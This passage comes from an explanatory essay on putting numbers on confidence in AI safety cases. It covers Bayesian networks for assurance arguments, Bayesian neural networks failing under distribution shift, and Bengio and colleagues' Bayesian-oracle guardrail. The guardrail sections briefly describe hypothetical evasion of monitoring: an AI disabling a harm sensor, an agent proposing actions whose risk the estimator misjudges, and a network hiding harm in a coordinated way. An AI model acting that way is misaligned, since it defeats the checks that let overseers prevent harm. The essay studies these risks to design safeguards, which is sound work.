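| Each addresses the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | highest of the three | 0.90 |
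| Each addresses the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The cyberattack example belongs in the third row, since staff can revise the safety case only after monitoring has detected the attack. Barrett and colleagues' figures for the later steps are conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, so multiplying the figures for all the steps is correct even though the steps are not independent. When the dependence is more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. They warn that software cannot derive one from the argument, because the argument doesn't show how its sub-claims depend on one another.

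### Where the numbers come from

A network's answers follow exactly from its graph and tables. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence in the component instead of 90%, the same pass would have raised it only to 83%. Any claim that the network is well calibrated therefore depends on where its numbers came from. Failure records can supply some of them, but Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found no trustworthy source for numbers describing the strength of safety evidence. Reviewers also cannot easily check the results against experience, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

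Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities from a panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and had them revise their estimates in up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But its forecasts were also less extreme, which can by itself improve a calibration score.

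The panel then estimated the probability that particular objections to the cyber argument were correct. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is fairly repeatable, but not that it is accurate. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reported medium confidence would be repeatable too.

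The tables also don't record how uncertain their numbers are. Suppose the 5% in the component example comes from a trial in which a valid test passed one of 20 components known to be unsafe. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Over that range, confidence in a component that passes falls from 98.1% to 95.9%. If the test had instead passed 50 of 1,000 unsafe components, confidence would range only from 97.6% to 97.8%, but the network gives 97.7% in both cases.

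To show the difference, engineers have to model doubt about the table separately from the randomness the table describes. They can add a node for the unknown rate, with a probability distribution over its possible values. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) instead gives each claim separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, such as 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14. A separation claim about either model is easier to inspect than one about a neural network because the engineers have labelled which numbers describe noise and which describe ignorance, though those labels may be wrong.

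### Missing causes and hidden evidence

Suppose the supplier changes an alloy after the component has passed its test. The network has no node for the alloy, so confidence stays at 97.7%. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "ontological" uncertainty for gaps in a specification that arise because nobody can foresee every condition a system will meet. The leakage setting can reserve some probability for unlisted causes, but somebody has to guess its value, and it doesn't rise when such a cause appears. A detection claim about a Bayesian network can therefore cover only the causes that somebody included in the network.

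A network may also respond too weakly to a problem it does include. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods of calculating confidence, five of them based on Bayesian networks, and found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. In a network by Zhao and colleagues, one node represents whether the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%. Yet someone who completely distrusts the list has little reason to believe the system is safe.

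Another network, from the SERENE project, has one node for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same frequencies and severities, paired differently. In the first system the worst failures are among the rarest, and in the second they are the most common, so the second system's expected harm is about a million times greater. The network gives both systems the same safety result because it doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency.

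Six of the nine counterexamples show favourable evidence masking evidence that is missing or unfavourable. One tests a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability that lets people assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, an observer with a blurred view of a traffic light can assign some belief to "red or yellow". Graydon and Holloway applied the method to an argument covering 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. When they then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, support fell to 0.079.

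A related problem is a missing premise. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, studied a program that draws boxes around pedestrians and then enlarges them for safety. Their argument had two premises: that the enlarged boxes cover the human-drawn labels in the training data, and that the program behaves on the road as it does on those data. They used theorem-proving software to try to prove that the boxes always cover the pedestrian, but the proof failed because it also needed the premise that the labels cover the whole pedestrian. With full confidence in the original two premises, Dempster–Shafer rules could still give 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though it doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is only an upper limit. A Bayesian network missing the same premise would contain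 the same error.

### The case for explicit numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples arise because the methods use arithmetic to judge whether an argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with a distrusted hazard list before calculating anything. If they calculated anyway, multiplying by their confidence in the list would reduce the result to less than 0.1%. This reply works when reviewers already know which part of the argument is weak, but it works less well for the pedestrian labels, where the difficulty was noticing that a premise was missing.

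They also argue that numbers make assumptions easier to challenge. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a percentage would have prevented this. But people can also trust numbers over good judgement. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers worried about the seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk estimates that were too low.

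Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a Bayesian network supports their argument, partly unintentionally. It concerns a program that passes its tests, and includes nodes for the specification and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each test output is right. With invented probabilities, a pass gives 99.5% confidence that the program is correct. In the same network, an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, mostly because a wrong specification tends to make both the program and the oracle wrong. Testing only when the specification is highly testable reduces this to 13%.

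But the 33% doesn't match the published table. In the table, an incorrect program passes 30% of the time when the oracle is also wrong, which would make the overall figure about 14%. To produce the published results, that entry would have to be about 86%. Changing it from 30% to 86% raises the remaining doubt after a pass from 0.2% to 0.5%. A reader can find this discrepancy because the table is public, but couldn't have checked a verdict of "high confidence" by recalculating it.

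Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one, who had used Bayesian networks, had a positive view. Time is another obstacle to adoption, although Diemert and Weber estimate that applying Hobbs and Lloyd's method to an argument with about 350 nodes would take only 14 hours on average, compared with 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method. They assume that default settings cover most steps and that each choice about how confidence passes up the argument takes 30 seconds, which seems short for choosing a probability that somebody may later have to defend.

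For a bound claim, the calculated confidence matters because the argument itself may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for including this possibility:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a safety argument implies that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is one in 100 million, a tenth of the one-in-ten-million ceiling in Buhl and colleagues' example. Reviewers are 99% confident in the argument, and think the probability would be one in 10,000 if it were wrong. The overall probability is then about one in a million, ten times the ceiling, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the argument. This calculation still assumes that a single graph is correct, whereas some proposals would bound the probability of harm using a posterior over many theories.

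## A Bayesian neural network sampled almost exactly

An engineer can question an entry in a Bayesian network's table because the entry describes something in the world, such as how often a valid test passes an unsafe component. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) applies the same rule of probability to thousands or billions of weights, and a reviewer cannot question most of them this way. Its output depends on how accurately a program computes the posterior and on whether the assumptions behind the posterior are true. In 2021, researchers at New York University and Google computed a BNN's posterior accurately enough to largely rule out computational error as the cause of the network's failures.

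### Averaging over weights

The designers of a BNN start with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The training data then favour the weight settings that predict the correct labels:

posterior probability of weights ∝ probability of the training labels given those weights × prior probability of those weights

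To classify a new image, the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Suppose there were only three settings, equally likely beforehand, and the training labels had probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 under them. Their posterior probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they gave a new photograph a 99%, 90% and 5% probability of showing a cat, the BNN's prediction would be 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 87%. Ordinary training searches for the single most probable setting, which would give 99%.

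A real network has too many possible weight settings to list, so designers approximate the posterior. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and fits that distribution as closely to the posterior as possible. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of learned values. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights, which is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the predictions much worse. Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units in each run and treats the variation between runs as uncertainty about the weights.

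These shortcuts can give misleading results. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) states that variational BNNs are often overconfident on OOD inputs, and that earlier research attributes this to the approximation, not to Bayesian inference itself. If that is the whole explanation, a more accurate posterior should be less overconfident on those inputs.

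### Sampling with 512 processors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior without simplifying its shape. It simulates a ball rolling over a landscape in which more probable weight settings lie lower. The program pushes the ball in a random direction and follows its path for many small steps. An acceptance rule then decides whether to keep the new position or stay at the old one, which corrects the errors from moving in steps. If the program runs for long enough, it visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. But each step uses the whole training set, whereas a step of ordinary training uses a small batch.

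For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. A 20-layer network sorted the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and another network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps and roughly an hour. Three separate runs, or chains, produced 720 usable samples and required more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to study BNNs and did not recommend it for practical use.

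R-hat is a statistic for checking whether chains have converged. It compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one, and a value near 1 means that the chains agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had explored different weights while making similar predictions. Comparing chains cannot rule out an important region that none of them reached.

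On familiar photographs and reviews, the BNN was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks and gave the correct labels higher probability. To test distribution shift, Izmailov and colleagues used copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five strengths. The table also includes a sampler that takes less compute, uses small batches and has no acceptance rule.

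| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same answer as HMC on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Cheaper sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On corrupted images, the BNN sampled with HMC was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network. A poor approximation of the posterior cannot explain its low accuracy, because all three approximate methods did better than HMC. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted images may be a sign that a method approximates the posterior badly.

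Low accuracy is less dangerous if confidence falls with it, but the BNN's ECE on corrupted images was not consistently lower than the other methods'. On ordinary images its ECE was similar to the ensemble's, and its confidence tended to be slightly too low. This result depended on averaging the sampled networks' predictions, because for some images the networks switched between being nearly certain of the right answer and nearly certain of a wrong one.

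The BNN's confidence was also a fairly good detector of unfamiliar images. When these were photographs of other kinds of object, its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.853 for the ensemble and 0.882 for a specialised detector. When they were images of house numbers, which look much less like the training images, the BNN scored 0.881, the ensemble 0.853 and the specialised detector 0.991. The specialised detector did best in both tests, so a developer who only needs to detect unfamiliar images has little reason to compute a near-exact posterior.

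### Random weights on black pixels

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), traces the poor accuracy to weights that the training data contain no information about. The simplest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels of every image are black and so have the value zero. Each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a corner pixel contributes zero whatever its weight is.

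The paper states as a lemma that if an input is zero in every training example, and the prior treats its weight as independent of all the others, then the posterior for that weight is identical to the prior. The corner weights in each network that HMC samples are therefore random draws from the prior. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it instead moves the corner weights towards zero, the most probable value under a bell curve centred there.

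The difference has no effect while the corners stay black. Suppose 100 corner pixels feed into a unit, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If fog raises all these pixels to a brightness of 1, they add a different random number to the unit's input in each sampled network, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. In the ordinary network, they add almost nothing.

In a linear model, these random contributions would cancel out in the average. But many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged. This removes negative contributions that would have cancelled positive ones, so the average prediction changes.

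The same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the training data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. When corruption makes the pixels differ, this random difference between the weights affects the network's output.

Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights across the whole image, so no weight is specific to a corner and black corners need not cause problems. For these networks, Izmailov and colleagues prove a version of the result for relations that hold within every small patch of every training image. This version is relevant to their most striking comparison, in which a convolutional BNN and an ordinary network classified CIFAR-10 images at the strongest level of pixelation. The BNN got 44% right and the ordinary network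 69%, although the BNN had been more than five points better on clean images.

Experiments on MNIST support the explanation. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the BNN's first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the ordinary network's were close to zero. Noise only along those directions reduced the BNN's accuracy but not the ordinary network's. Noise along the directions in which the images vary most affected both about equally. The theory also predicts that rotating or shifting a digit will do less harm than noise, because these changes tend to preserve the linear relations, and BNNs were most competitive on such changes. On foggy or brightened digits, one convolutional BNN did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

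Deep ensembles avoid the problem because every member is an ordinary network whose unused weights are close to zero. This amounts to assuming that anything absent from the training data is irrelevant. If a bright corner meant that the image was upside down, it would still have almost no effect on any member, so the members would agree and the ensemble would give no warning.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a Gaussian prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. Its covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs don't vary at all, the prior variance is just ε. This prior made BNNs competitive with ensembles on several shifts, but they were still less accurate than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered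 contrast. It also helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST, so the researchers had to design a second prior for it. Another suggestion was to sharpen the posterior so that it concentrates on the best-fitting weights. This closed the gap in a small test in the first paper but brought only marginal gains overall on CIFAR-10 in the follow-up.

### Confidence far from the data

Ordinary networks have a different weakness, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*: under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each, so an input moving outward in a straight line eventually enters a region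 that it never leaves. From there, the class scores change at constant and generally different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps widening. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by one constant, cannot prevent this. If the constant is 2, confidence reaches the same level when the input is about twice as far away. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues found high confidence on artificial noise images.

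Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that a posterior over the last layer's weights alone fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their data. The gap between two scores grows in proportion to the distance from the data, but so does its standard deviation across the posterior. Confidence therefore levels off, although not necessarily at a low value. If the mean gap is always two standard deviations above zero, confidence averaged over the posterior levels off at about 98%.

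*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that even an exact posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the prior allows only two relations between inputs and outcomes, and they differ for every input. Once the training data have ruled one out, no uncertainty about the relation remains, even for unfamiliar inputs. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires a prior that allows many relations that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. A BNN's architecture and the prior on its weights together determine its prior over relations.

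They tested this with infinitely wide networks, for which exact formulas exist. With some architectures, uncertainty was low near the training data and rose away from them, but with ReLU units it did not follow this pattern. In a test with two handwritten digits, one familiar image had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing from another dataset. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, behaved much like the infinite ones on simple problems.

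A prior can also improve a model's predictions while making it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the data followed a repeating pattern, a prior that assumed repetition cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014. But the model also made confident predictions far outside the range of the training data, where the pattern might no longer hold.

Tests on familiar data will not reveal such problems. In the HMC experiments, changing the prior's width or shape made little difference to accuracy on ordinary test data, and D'Angelo and Henning show two priors that fit the same data well but give very different uncertainty away from that data. A developer therefore has to justify the prior with knowledge about unfamiliar inputs, which a safety case usually lacks.

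### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

HMC requires far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers now apply Bayesian methods to a small part of one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and adding a correction, the product of two thin matrices, to some layers. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference to learn a distribution over these matrices. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

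They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on a small shift from the training questions (two other sets of science questions) and a large one (questions about computer science, engineering, law and health). The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Method | Familiar questions | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
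| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 15.8 to 22.2 | 34.2 to 38.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 6.3 to 9.4 | 16.1 to 22.7 |
| Laplace approximation | 3.5 | 3.1 to 5.5 | 12.8 to 23.9 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 5.2 to 8.1 | 11.1 to 20.4 |

Bayesian-LoRA was much better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning under both shifts, but a calibration claim based on the familiar questions would still have been wrong under the large shift. On law questions, for example, the model got 38% right and its calibration error was 16.5 points, nearly three times as high as on familiar questions.

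Temperature scaling, which needs no posterior, also achieved most of the improvement under the large shift. Averaged over the four subjects, the error was about 36 points for ordinary LoRA, 18 for temperature scaling and 15 for Bayesian-LoRA. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, likewise find that temperature scaling is often competitive on the usual tests. They note that fine-tuning barely improves newer models on many of these tests. On one set of science questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian method was mainly a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model that already answered most of the questions correctly. They propose harder tasks, such as matching a graph to its formula, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67% to 97%.

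Bayesian-LoRA also captures only a small part of the uncertainty about a model. Its distribution covers fewer than five million added values, while about seven billion original weights stay fixed. If the original training left an error that fine-tuning doesn't correct, all the sampled versions are likely to share it.

### Exact computation and true assumptions

An exact posterior guarantees calibration only on average over the situations that the prior describes. In the earlier example, a coin of unknown bias had a 75% chance of heads after eight heads in ten tosses. If the machine that makes the coins produces every bias equally often, 75% of the next tosses will be heads among all coins with this record. If it makes only fair coins, the figure is 50%, even though the calculation contains no error. For a BNN, nobody can check whether the prior matches the process that produces the real cases.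 A calibration claim therefore needs a test on the stated population, just as it would for an ordinary network, and a new test for each kind of shift.

A detection claim needs measurements on specific kinds of outlier, such as the house numbers in the HMC experiment. D'Angelo and Henning suggest an additional test, which involves generating inputs on which the BNN has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. If some of them look like nonsense, the developer has found inputs that the detector would wrongly accept. This test can expose a bad detector without a list of outliers, but it cannot cover every possible image.

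Disagreement between sampled networks has a clear meaning as uncertainty about the weights, which seems to strengthen the case for a separation claim. But uncertainty about the weights is only part of epistemic uncertainty. If no setting of the weights can represent the true relation, more data still narrow the posterior, so the disagreement shrinks while the error remains. Even a perfect sampler would not correct this. Experiments in which researchers know the true noise test the separation more directly.

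A bound claim is hard to support because of the computation it needs as well as its assumptions. Suppose weight settings with a total posterior probability of one in 1,000 would make a car miss a certain pedestrian. Even if the 720 samples were independent, there would be a 49% chance that none of them made this error. To show with 95% confidence that the error's posterior probability is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent samples without the error. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 experiment, with three chains running at once, that would take about 1,000 hours on 512 processors. That bound would still depend on the prior and the architecture, and the BNN that got 56% of the most heavily pixelated images wrong had passed its convergence checks.

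## A proposal to bound the probability of harm with a Bayesian posterior

A BNN averages the predictions of its weight settings, so a few settings that predict an accident hardly affect the result. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious use of a posterior, in which a program called a guardrail checks each action an AI system is about to take. The guardrail blocks the action if one plausible theory predicts harm, even when the average over all theories looks acceptable. Under the paper's assumptions, the true probability of harm is no higher than a figure the guardrail can calculate beforehand, so the posterior itself would support the bound claim.

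### The cautious theory

A theory here is a full account of how the observations arise, and it gives a probability of harm for every action. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. The highest harm probability given by any theory is a safe upper bound, because the correct theory's probability cannot be higher. But some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the guardrail also takes account of each theory's posterior probability. It finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its upper bound.

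Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant is about to open a valve, and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The products add up to about 0.048, which is the average probability of harm. Theory C has the largest product, so the cautious figure is 0.9. If the plant's owners accept a harm probability of up to 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average opens the valve, but one that uses the cautious figure keeps it shut.

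This caution keeps the valve closed even though the same posterior gives a 95% chance that A or B is true and that opening the valve carries a risk of 1% or less. Theory C determines the cautious figure until C's posterior falls to about 0.3%, when the figure drops abruptly to 0.01. Five observations, each twice as likely under A and B as under C, would be enough to cause that drop. But if C differs from the others only about what happens when the valve opens, a closed valve produces no such observations and the block could be permanent. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the system.

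### Independent observations

The paper's first results assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, and no two theories may give the same distribution of observations. If the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior above zero, then with probability 1:

P(τ* | first t observations) → 1 as t → ∞

Statisticians call this posterior consistency, and the proof uses a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob. Each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under them, and on average this favours the true theory. If a coin is fair and the other theory is that it lands heads 60% of the time, the odds typically reach 1,000 to 1 after about 340 tosses. If the other theory is 51% heads, this takes about 34,500 tosses.

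The harm bound follows in one line. Write P(τ) for a theory's posterior, h(τ) for its probability of harm and τ' for the cautious theory. Once the true theory has the largest posterior:

P(τ*) × h(τ') ≥ P(τ') × h(τ') ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*)

The first step holds because no posterior exceeds P(τ*), and the second because τ' has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ') ≥ h(τ*), so the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

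The bound can fail badly before the true theory has the highest posterior probability. Suppose C is true, and A gives a harm probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. A's product is now 0.07, the largest of the three, so raising A's harm probability has lowered the "cautious" figure from 0.9 to 0.1. That is even lower than the average, which is now about 0.12. The result guarantees that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior probability, but not after how many observations. A developer therefore can't tell from this result whether the bound already applies.

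### Observations that depend on earlier actions

An AI system's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove a second version of the bound that doesn't assume independent observations. This version holds at every time step with confidence 1 − δ.

The proof starts from the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which cannot rise on average while the true theory generates the data. The paper compares this inverse to a share price. If a share price cannot rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. Otherwise, a buyer could expect to profit by planning to sell when it reached that level. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

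The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

In the valve example, the shares are 1 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.05 for C. An α of 0.01 keeps all three theories and gives a limit of 0.9. An α of 0.1 drops C and lowers the limit to 0.01. With equal priors on the three theories, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.017, which would keep C. Raising α to 0.1 would make the system more useful but lower the confidence to 70%. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00000005.

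### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features with values of 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and every reward includes random noise. An episode lasts at most 25 turns, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore risks an explosion by seeking high rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists counts as a theory, and all have the same prior probability.

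They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the harm probability above which a guardrail blocks an action.

| Probability of harm the guardrail uses | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The true one, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| The average over theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits |
| That of the theory with the largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
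| The highest among theories kept, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward |
| The highest among theories kept, α near 1 | Frequent explosions |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the plain average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious theory to the average, even though the true theory was on the list and harm had an exact definition. The theoretical guarantee also covers only a small part of the range tested. With equal priors on 1,024 theories, it gives no confidence unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the probability of harm for actions whose true probability was 0.5.

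The episodes were not safe at the 0.1 limit even when the risk of each action was known exactly. If each of the 25 actions in an episode carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion is about 93%. Keeping the risk for a whole episode at 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per action. A safety case that bounds the risk of single actions therefore also needs to limit their number or their combined risk.

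### Whether the true theory is on the list

If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never settle. The paper gives the example of a fair coin where the only theories allowed are a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. If the biases are 60% each way, a surplus of 20 heads gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 for the heads theory, and in over half of all runs of 1,000 tosses one side leads by at least that much. The posterior will often assign a false theory a probability close to 1, and over time it will swing between the two.

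Bengio and colleagues reply that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and a theory can predict them well while being wrong about a rare disaster.

Another reply is to make the list as large as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research programme for a "Scientist AI", which would explain data and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part generates theories, and a neural network called the inference machine uses them to estimate probabilities. The theories can be of any length, but a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it.

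This makes it more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but weakens the bound. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². A pessimistic theory would then influence decisions until its posterior was extremely small. Enough data can reduce it that far, but only if the theory wrongly predicts what the system observes.

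### What counts as harm

The bound applies to whatever event the designers call harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. If the AI system disables the sensor, the records start to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one.

Bengio and colleagues answer that, with a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories for as long as the sensor works. It can then block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm, which requires somebody to have defined harm that way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the idea to ambiguous instructions and proposes blocking an action if any plausible interpretation of the safety rules makes a violation too likely.

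### Computing the posterior

No computer can calculate an exact posterior over all theories of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training neural networks to approximate it, and notes that researchers have so far used such methods only on short theories in narrow domains. A BNN's posterior over network weights can fail under distribution shift even when sampled almost exactly. The paper distinguishes its approach from a BNN because the posterior would cover causal theories instead of weights. Those theories might be easier to inspect, but the prior over them would still need justification.

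Limited computing power leaves an error that the paper calls "computational uncertainty". If a network's estimate of harm is imprecise, designers can put a confidence interval around it and use a stricter limit. This doesn't help if the network never finds an important theory, which for the cautious guardrail could be the only one that predicts a disaster. The paper compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, and suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as a starting point.

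According to Bengio and colleagues, finding the theories to keep is also much harder than approximating the posterior. They add that an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. The guardrail's risk estimates would then be wrong far more often than a test on ordinary actions suggests.

### The return to an average

In July 2026, LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, published a longer safety argument for the Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The guardrail now uses a single network that approximates the averaged posterior, instead of searching for a cautious theory. It compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if the system abstains, and blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount.

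If the probability of harm is 0.001 with the valve shut, opening it raises the average probability to 0.048 and multiplies the odds by about 50. The guardrail would block opening the valve if its limit were a tenfold rise in the odds, but not if its limit were a hundredfold rise. Under theory C alone, the odds would rise about 9,000-fold. The new guardrail is easier to compute, but an improbable theory that predicts disaster has less influence on it.

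The paper also proves that confident errors, such as an estimate below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%, become rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the network's predictions approach the posterior on the questions it is given in use, which is the main thing a developer would need to show.

The central theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a network which hides harm in a coordinated way:

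probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with similar training error, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The paper argues that C is small because training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers, and that R is small because severe harm requires a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. In its example, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the guardrail makes 10,000 separate errors. If 1% of networks make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if one flaw causes all the errors, the share could be 1%. The theorem does not assume independence. However, nobody can compute C or R directly, and tests can only show that a proposed value of R is too low.

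The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data are insufficient to reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The argument excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes, which a bound on the total probability of harm would have to include.

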